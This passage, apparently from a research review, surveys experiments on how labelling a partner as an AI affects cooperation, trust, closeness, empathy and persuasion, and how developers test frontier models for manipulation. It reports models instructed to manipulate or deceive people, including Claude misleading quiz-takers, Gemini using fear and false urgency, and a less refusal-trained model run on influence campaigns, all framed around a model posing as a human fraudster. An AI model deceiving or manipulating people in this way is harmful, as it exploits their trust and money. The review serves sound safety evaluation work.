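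In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, though, the machine could retaliate. British students played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2, knowing that it was an AI. They cooperated in 49% of rounds when they couldn't communicate with it. Cooperation rose to 84% with one typed conversation before each game, and to 85% with one before every round.

Guilt isn't needed to explain this cooperation. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a player could expect four more on average:

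expected further rounds = 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 4

A player who defected on a cooperative partner immediately gained 7 points (37 instead of 30). If the partner then refused to cooperate again, the defector would lose 13 points in every later round (17 instead of 30), for an average total loss of 52 points. A selfish player who expected this would therefore cooperate. This may be why participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate with the AI, although Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people break promises to computers more easily than to humans.

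Participants cooperated about 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another student when the two players could chat before every round. The gap was only borderline significant, and it had become statistically uncertain by the last three games. Anwar and Georgalos therefore find no sign of a "machine penalty" once people can communicate.

This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because much more than belief varied. GPT-5.2 wrote its own messages, opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten, and rarely defected first. The chat window was open for 120 seconds with the AI and 40 with a human, and the two groups came from different universities. The comparison is between opposite corners of the two-by-two table, so the model's reliable behaviour could easily hide a 10-point penalty for being an AI. (The group that couldn't chat also came from a different university from the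 groups that chatted with the AI, but the jump from 49% to 84% seems too large to blame on that.)

The students also seemed to be less watchful with the model. The most common strategy against a human was tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move), while against GPT-5.2 it was to cooperate whatever the partner did. An estimated 40% of players did this with GPT-5.2, compared with 15% with a human. A dishonest partner could easily exploit such players. But GPT-5.2 betrayed people so rarely that these estimates can't reliably separate players who would have kept cooperating after a betrayal from players who never experienced one.

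### Trust people report and trust they act on

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested whether making an AI seem more human leads people to trust it with more money. In the study, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers told everyone that it was an AI. The most humanlike version had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, wrote informally and warmly, and varied the speed of its replies. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and kept to a neutral, factual tone.

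Each participant then received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled this amount, and the AI decided how much to return. People rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale and wrote it more messages, but sent it almost exactly the same amount. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more. Their self-reported trust didn't rise overall either.

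The researchers varied the chatbot's appearance, timing and words, but participants believed it was an AI in every condition. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a friendly manner alone doesn't persuade people to hand over more money to a known AI, at least after a few minutes of small talk. It can't show what would happen if people thought the chatbot was a person. The researchers also told participants that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, which a fraudster would be unlikely to disclose.

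Humanlike design raised the trust that Brazilian participants reported, but one of the humanlike versions lowered it among Japanese participants. These comparisons had only about 100 people per version in each country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat them as exploratory. People who report more or less trust also may not change what they do with their money.

Anwar and Georgalos describe a meta-analysis of 163 studies by Qin and colleagues, which found that people prefer an AI to a human only when they think the AI is more capable and see no need for personal treatment. This preference was weaker in studies of behaviour than in studies of attitudes. Attitudes and behaviour differed widely in the American trust game, where people said they expected the AI to cooperate and then kept its share.

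### Sales, debts and donations

Unlike the economic games, sales and fundraising involve a direct request for money. The best-known field experiment on disclosure is *Machines vs. Humans* by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in which a company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. A voice bot that didn't identify itself sold about as much as proficient human workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot said at the start of the call that it was a bot, purchases fell by about 80%.

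The comparison between the two versions of the bot comes close to isolating the effect of the label, because both used the same voice and sales script. But customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and ended their calls sooner, so they heard less of the pitch. Luo and colleagues found that hang-ups alone didn't account for the result. Revealing the bot later in the process weakened the negative effect, which suggests that the timing of a label can matter as much as its wording.

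An 80% fall is far larger than any label effect in the games or the opinion experiments. It is a poor guide to the size of the effect for present models, because the bot made highly structured calls for one company, years before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, and the fall was smaller among customers with more experience of AI. In newer experiments with language models, people have also cooperated less with partners they believed were machines, so the direction of the effect has held up better than its size.

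*How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?* by Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared AI and human callers trying to collect overdue consumer debts. The AI callers were substantially less effective. Replacing them with humans six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid slightly less of the original debt. They were also more likely to miss later payments.

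This result can't be attributed to what borrowers may have believed about the caller, because the AI and human callers also differed in voice, words and skill. Choi and colleagues suggest that the AI was worse at getting promises that borrowers felt bound to keep. That would fit the finding that Americans felt less guilt towards machines, but human callers may also have been better at noticing hesitation and pressing for a payment date.

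Shi, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, had a chatbot ask 790 people to donate to charity, and varied its stated identity and the questions it asked. People who thought they were talking to a human were more likely to donate. A request for a donation is closer to Anna's request than a loan or a debt is. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of belief, because the conversation itself may have shaped whether people thought the chatbot was human.

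### When people trust or confide in a machine more

Whether people trust machines more than humans for health information depends on whether one compares their words or their labels. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 142 people answers to health questions, some written by human professionals and some by a language model, and varied the label separately. Participants trusted the model's answers more than the professionals', but trusted answers labelled as human more than answers labelled as AI. Content and belief had opposite effects, as in the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues.

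A second experiment with 40 people produced similar ratings. The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart activity and skin temperature, and from these could predict with 73% accuracy whether someone would report high or low trust. Both results concern reported trust and don't show whether anyone would follow the advice. Sun and colleagues cite a study by Reis and colleagues in which people were less willing to follow medical advice when they believed AI was involved. A test that tells participants the advice comes from an AI could therefore underestimate the influence of a model that passes as a doctor.

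The effect may reverse when people have something embarrassing to say. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest it may be easier to give a bot negative feedback, because neither side has to worry about saving face. *It's Only a Computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014) tested a related idea by telling some participants that a virtual interviewer was automated and others that a person was controlling it. Those who believed it was automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and made less effort to create a good impression. Observers also rated them as more willing to open up.

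What participants were told about who was in control varied separately from who actually was, so the study is evidence about the effect of belief, although it predates language models. People who feel less guilty about cheating a machine may also feel less ashamed in front of one. If so, a test in which participants are told they are talking to an AI could overstate how much personal information a model would obtain while posing as Anna, even if it understated how much money the model would collect.

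## Closeness, empathy and emotional effort

A fraudster who uses a model to play Anna will probably wait until after the first evening to have her mention the dog. She will first ask the man about his childhood and tell him about hers, and he may think of her as a friend by the time the dog falls ill. A tester therefore needs to know how much of that friendship depends on his believing she is a person.

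### Making friends with a script

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 492 students in Germany. The study used a written version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers answer the same personal questions and read each other's answers. Each participant had a supposed partner of the same gender, because the researchers were interested in friendship, not romance. After three warm-up questions, participants answered either eight small-talk questions or eight "deep-talk" questions, such as one about their most treasured memory.

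The researchers had collected all the partners' answers beforehand, so nobody was chatting with a live partner. Students had written the human answers in a laboratory, believing that someone else in the room would read them, and the researchers used the answers of three women and three men picked at random. Google's PaLM 2 had written the AI answers in February 2024 from a one-sentence prompt to invent six typical students and answer as them. To make the exchange seem live, the researchers added a virtual waiting room and random pauses, and ran the experiment only between 4 and 9 pm.

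Participants then rated their closeness to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles that overlapped to increasing degrees. In the first study, everyone was told that the partner was human. After deep talk, closeness averaged 4.48 for the AI's answers and 3.85 for the human ones, a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations. After small talk, closeness was higher for the human answers, at 4.33 against 3.82, but chance could explain that difference.

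The second study added two groups who had the deep-talk exchange with a supposed AI, giving the two-by-two design described earlier. The right-hand figures below are approximations calculated from the averages that Kleinert and colleagues report.

| Closeness after deep talk | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human's answers | 3.85 | 3.7 |
| AI's answers | 4.48 | 3.7 |

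Averaged over both rows, the AI label lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, a drop of about 0.24 standard deviations. The label accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in scores. The bottom row matters more for fraud, and there the label seems to have lowered closeness by about 0.7 points.

The paper's full title includes the claim that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The results in the table fit that claim, but the interaction between author and label wasn't significant (p = 0.16), and a study of this size had little chance of detecting one. The evidence that the AI label lowers closeness is stronger than the evidence that it lowers closeness more for AI-written answers than for human-written ones.

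People still grew closer to a partner they believed was an AI. Their closeness rose by 1.03 points between the warm-up and the end, compared with 1.21 points for people who believed the partner was human. More than half of the final gap between the two groups was present before the eight main questions, so the AI label seems to have lowered initial closeness more than it reduced the later increase.

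#### Two proposed explanations

Kleinert and colleagues think the AI's answers did well because they revealed more. They counted words about oneself, emotions and social life, and the AI's answers scored 38.0 against 32.3 for the human ones. Participants felt closer to partners who scored higher. A person who opens up to a stranger risks being judged or let down, but a model can invent a painful memory without that risk. However, the study compared only six invented students with six real ones, so any other difference between the two sets could have produced the correlation between score and closeness.

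The second explanation is that participants put in less effort themselves. People who believed the partner was an AI wrote about 8% less, and people who wrote less felt less close. The researchers assigned the labels, so the label probably caused the shorter answers. It is less clear that shorter answers reduced closeness, since people may also write less to someone they don't feel close to. Even if the whole correlation were causal, shorter answers would explain only about a quarter of the label's effect on closeness.

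Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* (2026) describes a person or chatbot responding to what participants wrote, but the answers were scripted and stayed the same however little a participant wrote. The label could therefore reduce closeness more in a live conversation, where replies depend on what the participant writes. On the other hand, a live model could ask about the childhood dog that someone had just mentioned, which a script can't do.

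PaLM 2 is also very old now, and the participants were all students aged 18 to 35. The human writers weren't trying to make friends, so the result doesn't show that a model would beat a person who was trying to. Kleinert and colleagues included a trust game with real money, which would have been the most useful measure for a test of fraud, but nearly half of the participants sent the maximum, leaving too little variation to analyse.

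#### A dating experiment with no penalty

*10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to Anna's. Its 307 participants answered ten questions from a similar closeness exercise and then read the answers of their "perfect match". ChatGPT had written all of these answers, but the researchers told some participants that the match was a human and others that it was an AI. The stated source had no significant effect on closeness or romantic interest, which depended instead on how good and how humanlike participants found the answers.

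With about 150 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. The average label effect in the German study was 0.24, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Together, they suggest a modest penalty for the AI label and don't rule out a much smaller one.

### Feeling heard

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a complicated situation in their lives. Either another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, wrote a reply, and the researchers kept the human and AI replies similar in length. Later, 456 people read the reply to their own story, with a label saying, truly or falsely, that a human or Bing Chat had written it.

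A Korean statistics course page, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, re-analyses the open data from this experiment. The table converts its results into approximate points on a seven-point scale, assuming groups of equal size.

| What people rated | Effect of having the AI write the reply | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| The reply captured what I said | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| I felt heard | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| The responder understood me | +0.7 | −0.7 |
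| I felt connected to the responder | +0.7 | −1.0 |

The AI's words had about the same effect on every measure. The AI label slightly lowered people's ratings of the text, but it lowered their ratings of connection with the writer three times as much.

There was no sign of an interaction. People felt more heard by the AI's replies than by the human ones under either label. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* points out that correctly labelled AI replies and correctly labelled human replies did equally well, because the gain of 0.6 points from the AI's words and the loss of 0.7 from the AI label roughly cancelled out. Kleinert and colleagues' description of this earlier result as a reversal of the AI's advantage therefore isn't quite right.

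Newer studies also find that people respond better to the wording of AI replies than to that of human ones. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) compared replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Readers rated the replies of three language models about 0.4 standard deviations more empathic than those of humans with a background in psychology. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 19 effects, in which the average AI advantage was 0.54. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support for people facing verbal harassment, participants felt 0.82 standard deviations more heard after a model's reply than after a human expert's. These advantages are larger than most of the label penalties in this section, so a model may comfort people better than a human would, even after it discloses that it is an AI.

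### What the label takes away

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) varied only the stated source of AI-written replies. In nine studies with 6,282 people, participants described emotional experiences and received replies from a model, labelled as written by either a human or an AI. They found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them.

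*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) describes and repeats the first of these studies. Participants wrote about a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds while another participant or an AI supposedly wrote a reply. The label made a difference of 0.34 standard deviations in the original, which had 725 participants, and 0.47 in the replication, which had 272 and used a newer model. The replication was a class project and its estimate is imprecise, but it gives no hint that the effect has gone away.

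Both teams divided empathy into understanding what someone feels, feeling it with them, and caring about them. In the replication, the AI label had significant effects on perceived shared feeling and care, while its effect on perceived understanding was smaller and not significant. This contrast alone is weak evidence that the effects differ. But Rubin and colleagues also found that the penalty came mainly from replies that stressed shared feeling and care, and *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* found a similar pattern. There, a model's advice scored 0.68 standard deviations higher than human advice on understanding, while the AI label lowered ratings of emotional empathy by 0.21 standard deviations.

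The AI label seems mostly to reduce people's sense that somebody cares. Part of this effect may reflect their beliefs about machines rather than how much the reply comforted them. Someone who thinks machines have no feelings will say no when asked whether a machine shared his sadness, even if its reply comforted him. This can't explain the whole effect, since the label also changed how people said they felt, but it is a reason to give more weight to recipients' own mood than to their ratings of the responder's empathy.

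People may also value the time and thought another person puts into a reply. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, participants who suspected, without being prompted, that an AI had helped with a "human" reply found it less empathic. Similarly, Zhu and Molnar's readers marked down Alex for using a chatbot. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some participants would wait days or weeks for a human's reply when a chatbot's was available immediately. Slowing the chatbot down wouldn't fix this, because the label's effect persisted when the researchers varied the delay.

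Wenger and colleagues (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people pick who would respond to them. *The AI empathy paradox* reports that they chose a human 57% to 62% of the time across four studies, even though they rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathic. That is a fairly mild preference, since around four in ten still chose the AI.

With medical advice, people apparently doubt whether an AI is competent, as well as whether it cares. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that an AI label made advice seem less empathic by 0.27 standard deviations and less reliable by almost exactly the same amount, but didn't affect how easy it was to understand. A label saying that a human and an AI had worked together lowered the empathy and reliability ratings as much as the AI label did.

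### Attachment to a known machine

People still become attached to systems they know are artificial. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* examined messages to a mental-health chatbot that doesn't pretend to be human. Many users thanked the chatbot, and one remarked that it made a special effort for people even though it had no emotions.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at Oxford and AISI, 2025) reports the largest experiment on such attachment. About 2,000 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,500 talked to it once and answered questions again a month later. Some participants discussed their feelings and personal lives, and others discussed government policy.

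The researchers varied how relationship-seeking Llama 3.1 was by using a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it writes. Adding the vector made the model warmer and more likely to claim feelings and experiences of its own. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Users can't easily override this effect through conversation, as they can an instruction in a prompt.

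The warmer versions made people feel more understood than the colder ones did, by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and sadder that the week's conversations were over, by 6 points. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, and the warmest version put some people off. People also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

At the end of the month, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% did so then. Politeness may explain the 28%, but it explains the increase less easily. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

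Kirk and colleagues describe a split between liking an AI and wanting it. The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, while sadness at parting grew. They classify 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, but sorting people by whether two scores went up or down would put about a quarter of them in this group by chance. The difference between versions is more informative, with about one extra person in this group for every 23 who talked to a warmer version instead of a colder one. A month of warm conversation did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

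For Anna's purposes, the striking result is that people felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts with the AI. They scored 68 out of 100 for this on average, well above their scores for feeling understood by it or relying on it. A model that discloses that it is an AI can evidently still collect a good deal of personal information. The trial can't show whether posing as a human would have changed how much it collected, because all the participants knew they were talking to an AI.

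### Reminders that it is a machine

A chatbot can be labelled as an AI in a banner, or it can mention this during the conversation. In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) studied the effect of such remarks and of other chatbot habits. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write both sides of 2,240 short conversations between a user and a chatbot. In some, the chatbot was assigned a habit, such as claiming emotions or mentioning, where relevant, that it was an AI. In the others, it was assigned none. People then read the conversations and rated the chatbot.

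In the first study, with 628 Americans, readers liked the chatbot less when it mentioned being an AI. They also had less "cognitive trust" in it, meaning willingness to rely on it for information or as a teammate. The readers already knew that they were rating an AI chatbot, so this was probably a reaction to the remark itself rather than another case of the penalty.

Companionable habits, in which the chatbot pretended to be more than a machine, together slightly lowered both liking and cognitive trust. Claiming a relationship with the user, such as by calling them "my darling", had the worst effect. In the second study, with 3,646 people in four countries, it also made the chatbot seem less human.

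These readers were onlookers, and a user may like an endearment that an onlooker finds embarrassing. Kirk and colleagues had participants hold the conversations themselves and found that moderate warmth increased attachment. A tester who asks outsiders to rate transcripts could therefore badly misjudge how an AI companion affects its users.

### Whether the penalty fades

The month-long trial offers mixed hints about whether the penalty shrinks as people get used to a particular AI. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week, although most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Feeling understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and fell faster with the warmer versions. That score should have risen if people had been gradually forgetting that nobody was there.

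Whether people believe they are talking to a human or an AI may affect how close they feel more than how much the conversation helps them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment with 25-minute conversations in which talking about emotions helped people whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. In the CompanionSim studies, frequent AI users liked and trusted the chatbots more than other participants did. But people who like chatbots presumably use them more, so this doesn't show that using AI reduces the penalty.

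The shortest experiment has the most relevant comparison. Over 15 minutes, Kleinert and colleagues' participants grew closer to a supposed AI almost as fast as to a supposed human, but they felt less close to it at the start and didn't catch up. To find out whether they would catch up in a month, researchers would have to run the long trial with a second group who believed that the model was a person. They would then have to tell that group the truth at the end, when some participants would presumably already be sad to say goodbye.

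## What participants are told in current tests of frontier models

Researchers who study source labels vary what participants are told about who wrote a message. Most researchers who test how well frontier models persuade people keep the stated source fixed because they are studying other questions, such as whether larger models persuade better or which tactics work. Participants still form some idea of whom they are talking to, and the results may partly depend on that idea.

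These tests measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) and how far people's beliefs or actions change as a result of talking to it (its efficacy). To measure efficacy, testers need a comparison, which can be no conversation, something to read, or a human baseline (the result that human persuaders get in the same task and interface).

### A model presented as an AI adviser

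*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments in which Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the finance experiments, the researchers told participants that they were trying out an AI investment platform. Participants divided an imaginary sum, £1,000 in the UK, between a safe fund and a risky one, discussed the choice with the model for at least five exchanges, and then divided the money again.

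The health experiments had a similar cover story about an AI health platform. Participants chose between two food supplements, one of which worked better but had a higher risk of side effects. In the policy experiments, they discussed a national policy and believed that local civic organisations were partners in the study.

The finance and health participants therefore knew that their adviser was an AI, but not that the researchers had given it a goal, such as getting people to put more money into the risky fund. In one version, the researchers also instructed the model to use particular manipulative tactics, and in the other they instructed it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. A third group of participants read six cards that favoured one of the options instead of talking to the model.

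Akbulut and colleagues measured changes of opinion and two kinds of action. The first was a commitment in principle, such as agreeing to sign a petition or see a financial adviser. The second involved money. In the UK policy experiment, for example, people could give up some or all of a £3 bonus to support a civic organisation. Participants learned at the end that the organisation, the funds and the supplements didn't exist. The study therefore involved a good deal of deception, but in the finance and health tasks none of it concerned whether the adviser was an AI.

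The model was more effective than the cards on three of the four measures in both finance and policy. It did worst in health, where only the version with manipulative instructions beat the cards, and on just one measure. The other version did worse than the cards on a different measure.

The cards are an awkward comparison because they came with stated sources of their own. The policy cards supposedly summarised opinions from Google searches, the finance cards gave analysts' views, and the health cards quoted reviews from a focus group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the reviews may have appealed to participants more than the other two. If so, the model did poorly in health partly because of where participants thought the cards' content came from.

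#### More tactics, similar results

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two versions produced similar outcomes on most measures, and they did not differ significantly on any measure in the policy experiments.

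Some difference may still exist. Each version had about 1,100 participants per subject, but only about half of them started out on the opposite side from the model and so could switch. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 7 or 8 percentage points in how many people switched. Still, the version that used the tactics more than three times as often did not do much better, though a tester who had counted only tactics would have expected it to.

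Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with smaller changes of opinion and behaviour. Perhaps they put people off, or perhaps the model used them when people were already resisting. Guilt may also work badly when the appeal comes from a chatbot. Americans in the economic games felt little guilt about exploiting a machine, so an appeal that fails from an AI adviser might succeed from Anna. Akbulut and colleagues didn't test a human label, so their results can't show whether it would.

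Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants mostly resembled each other. Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves or spend money in the health and policy experiments, although their existing opinions strengthened less. A company that tested only in the UK and the US would have missed these differences.

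### Political conversations on a large scale

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on a total of 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models for two to ten turns, and rated the statement again. The model had instructions to argue for a position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

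A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5, Grok-3 by 9.1 and an older version of GPT-4o by 8.6. Talking to GPT-4.5 moved opinions about one and a half times as much as reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues mainly studied what makes a model more persuasive. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were 1.6 points more persuasive. Open models gained more, 2.3 points, when they generated at least 12 possible replies each time and a second model chose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Adapting the arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points.

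None of these comparisons varied who participants thought they were talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues describe participants as enjoying "discussing politics with AI", and most probably recognised the model as an AI whatever instructions they were given. Nearly everyone did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's unlabelled UK chat, although that was at least a year later, when people had more experience of chatbots.

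If participants did think they were talking to an AI, the average effects may still fairly indicate how persuasive a bot that passes as human would be, since most experiments with labels found little difference for factual arguments about policy. The ranking of tactics is less likely to hold for such a bot. Instructions to rely on facts and evidence did best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, in which a campaigner listens without judging and exchanges personal experiences with the voter, did significantly worse than the plain instruction. A known AI has no personal experiences to exchange, but an AI posing as a neighbour could invent some. Deep canvassing might therefore do considerably better in an undisclosed test, while facts might do no better.

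Using facts worked, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The researchers used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to examine 466,769 claims. When told to use information, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

### A partner who might be either

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz-takers knew less about their partner. The researchers told them that it could be "another human participant or an AI" and that its input "may or may not be helpful". Each person then answered ten two-choice questions, covering trivia and predictions such as whether the stock market would rise. Of the 888 quiz-takers, 354 could chat with a human about each question, 354 could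 chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 worked alone.

For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz-takers chose the persuader's assigned answer. This makes the human baseline stronger than in studies that gave human writers no incentive to persuade.

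| Share of correct answers | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |
| Nobody (quiz-taker worked alone) | 70% | 70% |

When Claude argued for a wrong answer, quiz-takers chose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% when a human did. Both figures are higher than the share of people who were misled, because people who worked alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. Compared with working alone, Claude's deception lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, about twice the 8-point drop from human deception.

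Everyone who had a partner read the same statement about who it might be, so that statement can't explain Claude's advantage. Quiz-takers' beliefs about their partner still might, because they could have worked out what they were talking to. Claude had instructions to write casually and make occasional typing errors, but it wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, where the model's messages were four times as long as the humans', nearly everyone recognised the model as an AI.

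Liu and colleagues don't break down their results by what quiz-takers thought their partner was, and it is hard to guess in which direction recognising Claude would have shifted them. Logg and colleagues would predict that people rely more on a machine for questions that have a correct answer. If so, part of Claude's advantage came from people's trust in computers, and a model that passed as human would have done slightly worse, whereas it would have done better if quiz-takers distrusted machines.

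#### The advantage shrank

On the first question, people chose the answer Claude argued for about 13 percentage points more often than they chose the answer a human persuader argued for. This lead shrank by about 1 point with each further question, to about 4 points on the tenth. Nearly all of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. The human persuaders did as well at the end as at the beginning.

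One explanation is that people noticed Claude arguing for wrong answers. Some quiz-takers remained at least 80% sure of the right answer after Claude had argued against it. On later questions, they chose the answer Claude argued for 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% for people without such an experience. With human persuaders, the corresponding figures were 59.1% and 60.0%. This looks like the pattern Dietvorst and colleagues described, in which people forgive a human's mistakes more readily than a machine's. But grouping people by their earlier reactions tends to put the sceptics together, and people may also have tired of Claude's rather repetitive style.

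Quiz-takers could notice bad advice because they often knew the answer. Jones and colleagues used much harder questions, on which people averaged 47% in a trial run, and their participants hardly adjusted to a dishonest model unless the researchers showed them the correct answers. A fraud victim usually doesn't know the truth either, and may not discover the first lie until he has paid. Claude's performance on the opening question may therefore be a better guide to fraud than its average over ten questions.

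In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 was also better than humans at misleading people, by 35% to 28%, but had no significant advantage overall. The researchers reused the earlier human persuaders' results instead of recruiting new persuaders, so the two groups of quiz-takers may have differed in other ways.

Liu and colleagues conclude that safety training didn't stop either model from lying. But they had told the models that the task was a game the other person had consented to and that lying was "part of the fun". The experiment measures how well these models can deceive people, not how willing they are, because a model that bluffs when told that everyone has agreed to the game might refuse to deceive a stranger.

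### What developers test before release

Google DeepMind has made experiments on people part of its safety process. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced one for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues as the foundation for its tests in this area.

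The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still classes manipulation as a form of misuse. The experiments only partly match this classification, because someone who misuses a model can choose what to tell the victims. A test that presents the model as an AI platform covers a fraudulent investment service that advertises its AI, but not a criminal who has the model pose as a human.

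Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced a test of a different ability, whether a model can run an influence campaign by itself. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of this test, describes a simulated social media platform where the model has to cope with moderators and opponents. In one scenario, the aim is to discourage people from voting. Anthropic used a version of the model that was trained less to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals wouldn't hide what it could do.

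A good score on a test of influence operations shows that a model can organise a campaign and keep it going, but not how many real voters would stay at home as a result. The later system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also report such tests. For Opus 5, Anthropic added longer conversations about elections and measured the model's propensity to fail by counting how often its replies did so.

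The seven main findings at the start of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover subjects such as cybersecurity, resistance to misuse and alignment, but not how far the model can change people's minds. OpenAI reports that the model responds more safely than its predecessor to requests to commit fraud, and is better at avoiding emotional reliance in conversations with teenagers. Both results come from examining what the model writes or does. They help evaluators judge what it would do by default, but can't show how much money a fraudster would collect with a model that complied, or how attached a teenager would become.

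xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) replaces the person with another model. In a game called MakeMeSay, which OpenAI designed, one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword within 15 turns without saying it first. It loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against Grok 3 Mini, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI concludes that the model's persuasive abilities don't pose a significant risk.

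Results from a word game are too weak to support that conclusion. Grok-3, an older model from the same company, moved the political opinions of British adults by 9 points in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A model apparently does not need to be skilled at steering a conversation towards a codeword while hiding its purpose to change people's minds about politics.

### What a simulated user leaves out

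A simulated user is a model instructed to play the part of a person. It costs little and can't be harmed, so a tester can run thousands of conversations with it. Akbulut and colleagues also generated simulated conversations about policy. Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in these than with real people, under both sets of instructions. The researchers think this was because simulated participants behave differently from people in conversation. Using simulated users therefore changed the model's own behaviour, even though that should be the easiest part of manipulation to measure without people.

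Beliefs about the source are harder to simulate. Suppose a tester wants a model to play the man who is chatting to Anna. If the instructions say he believes she is a real woman, the tester has already decided what an experiment with people would have to find out. If the instructions don't mention it, his assumptions come from the model's training rather than from experience of dating sites. People often don't consider whether a machine wrote a message until somebody raises the possibility, but there is no particular reason to expect the same of a model.

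A simulated user may also react to the belief differently from a real person. Language models have learned how people react to machines largely from what people write about them, which is a poor guide to how people treat them. Many American players in the trust game, for example, exploited an AI even though they had expected it to cooperate. A simulated player might reproduce people's stated opinions but not their behaviour. It also has no money of its own to lose and may not feel awkward about refusing a request.

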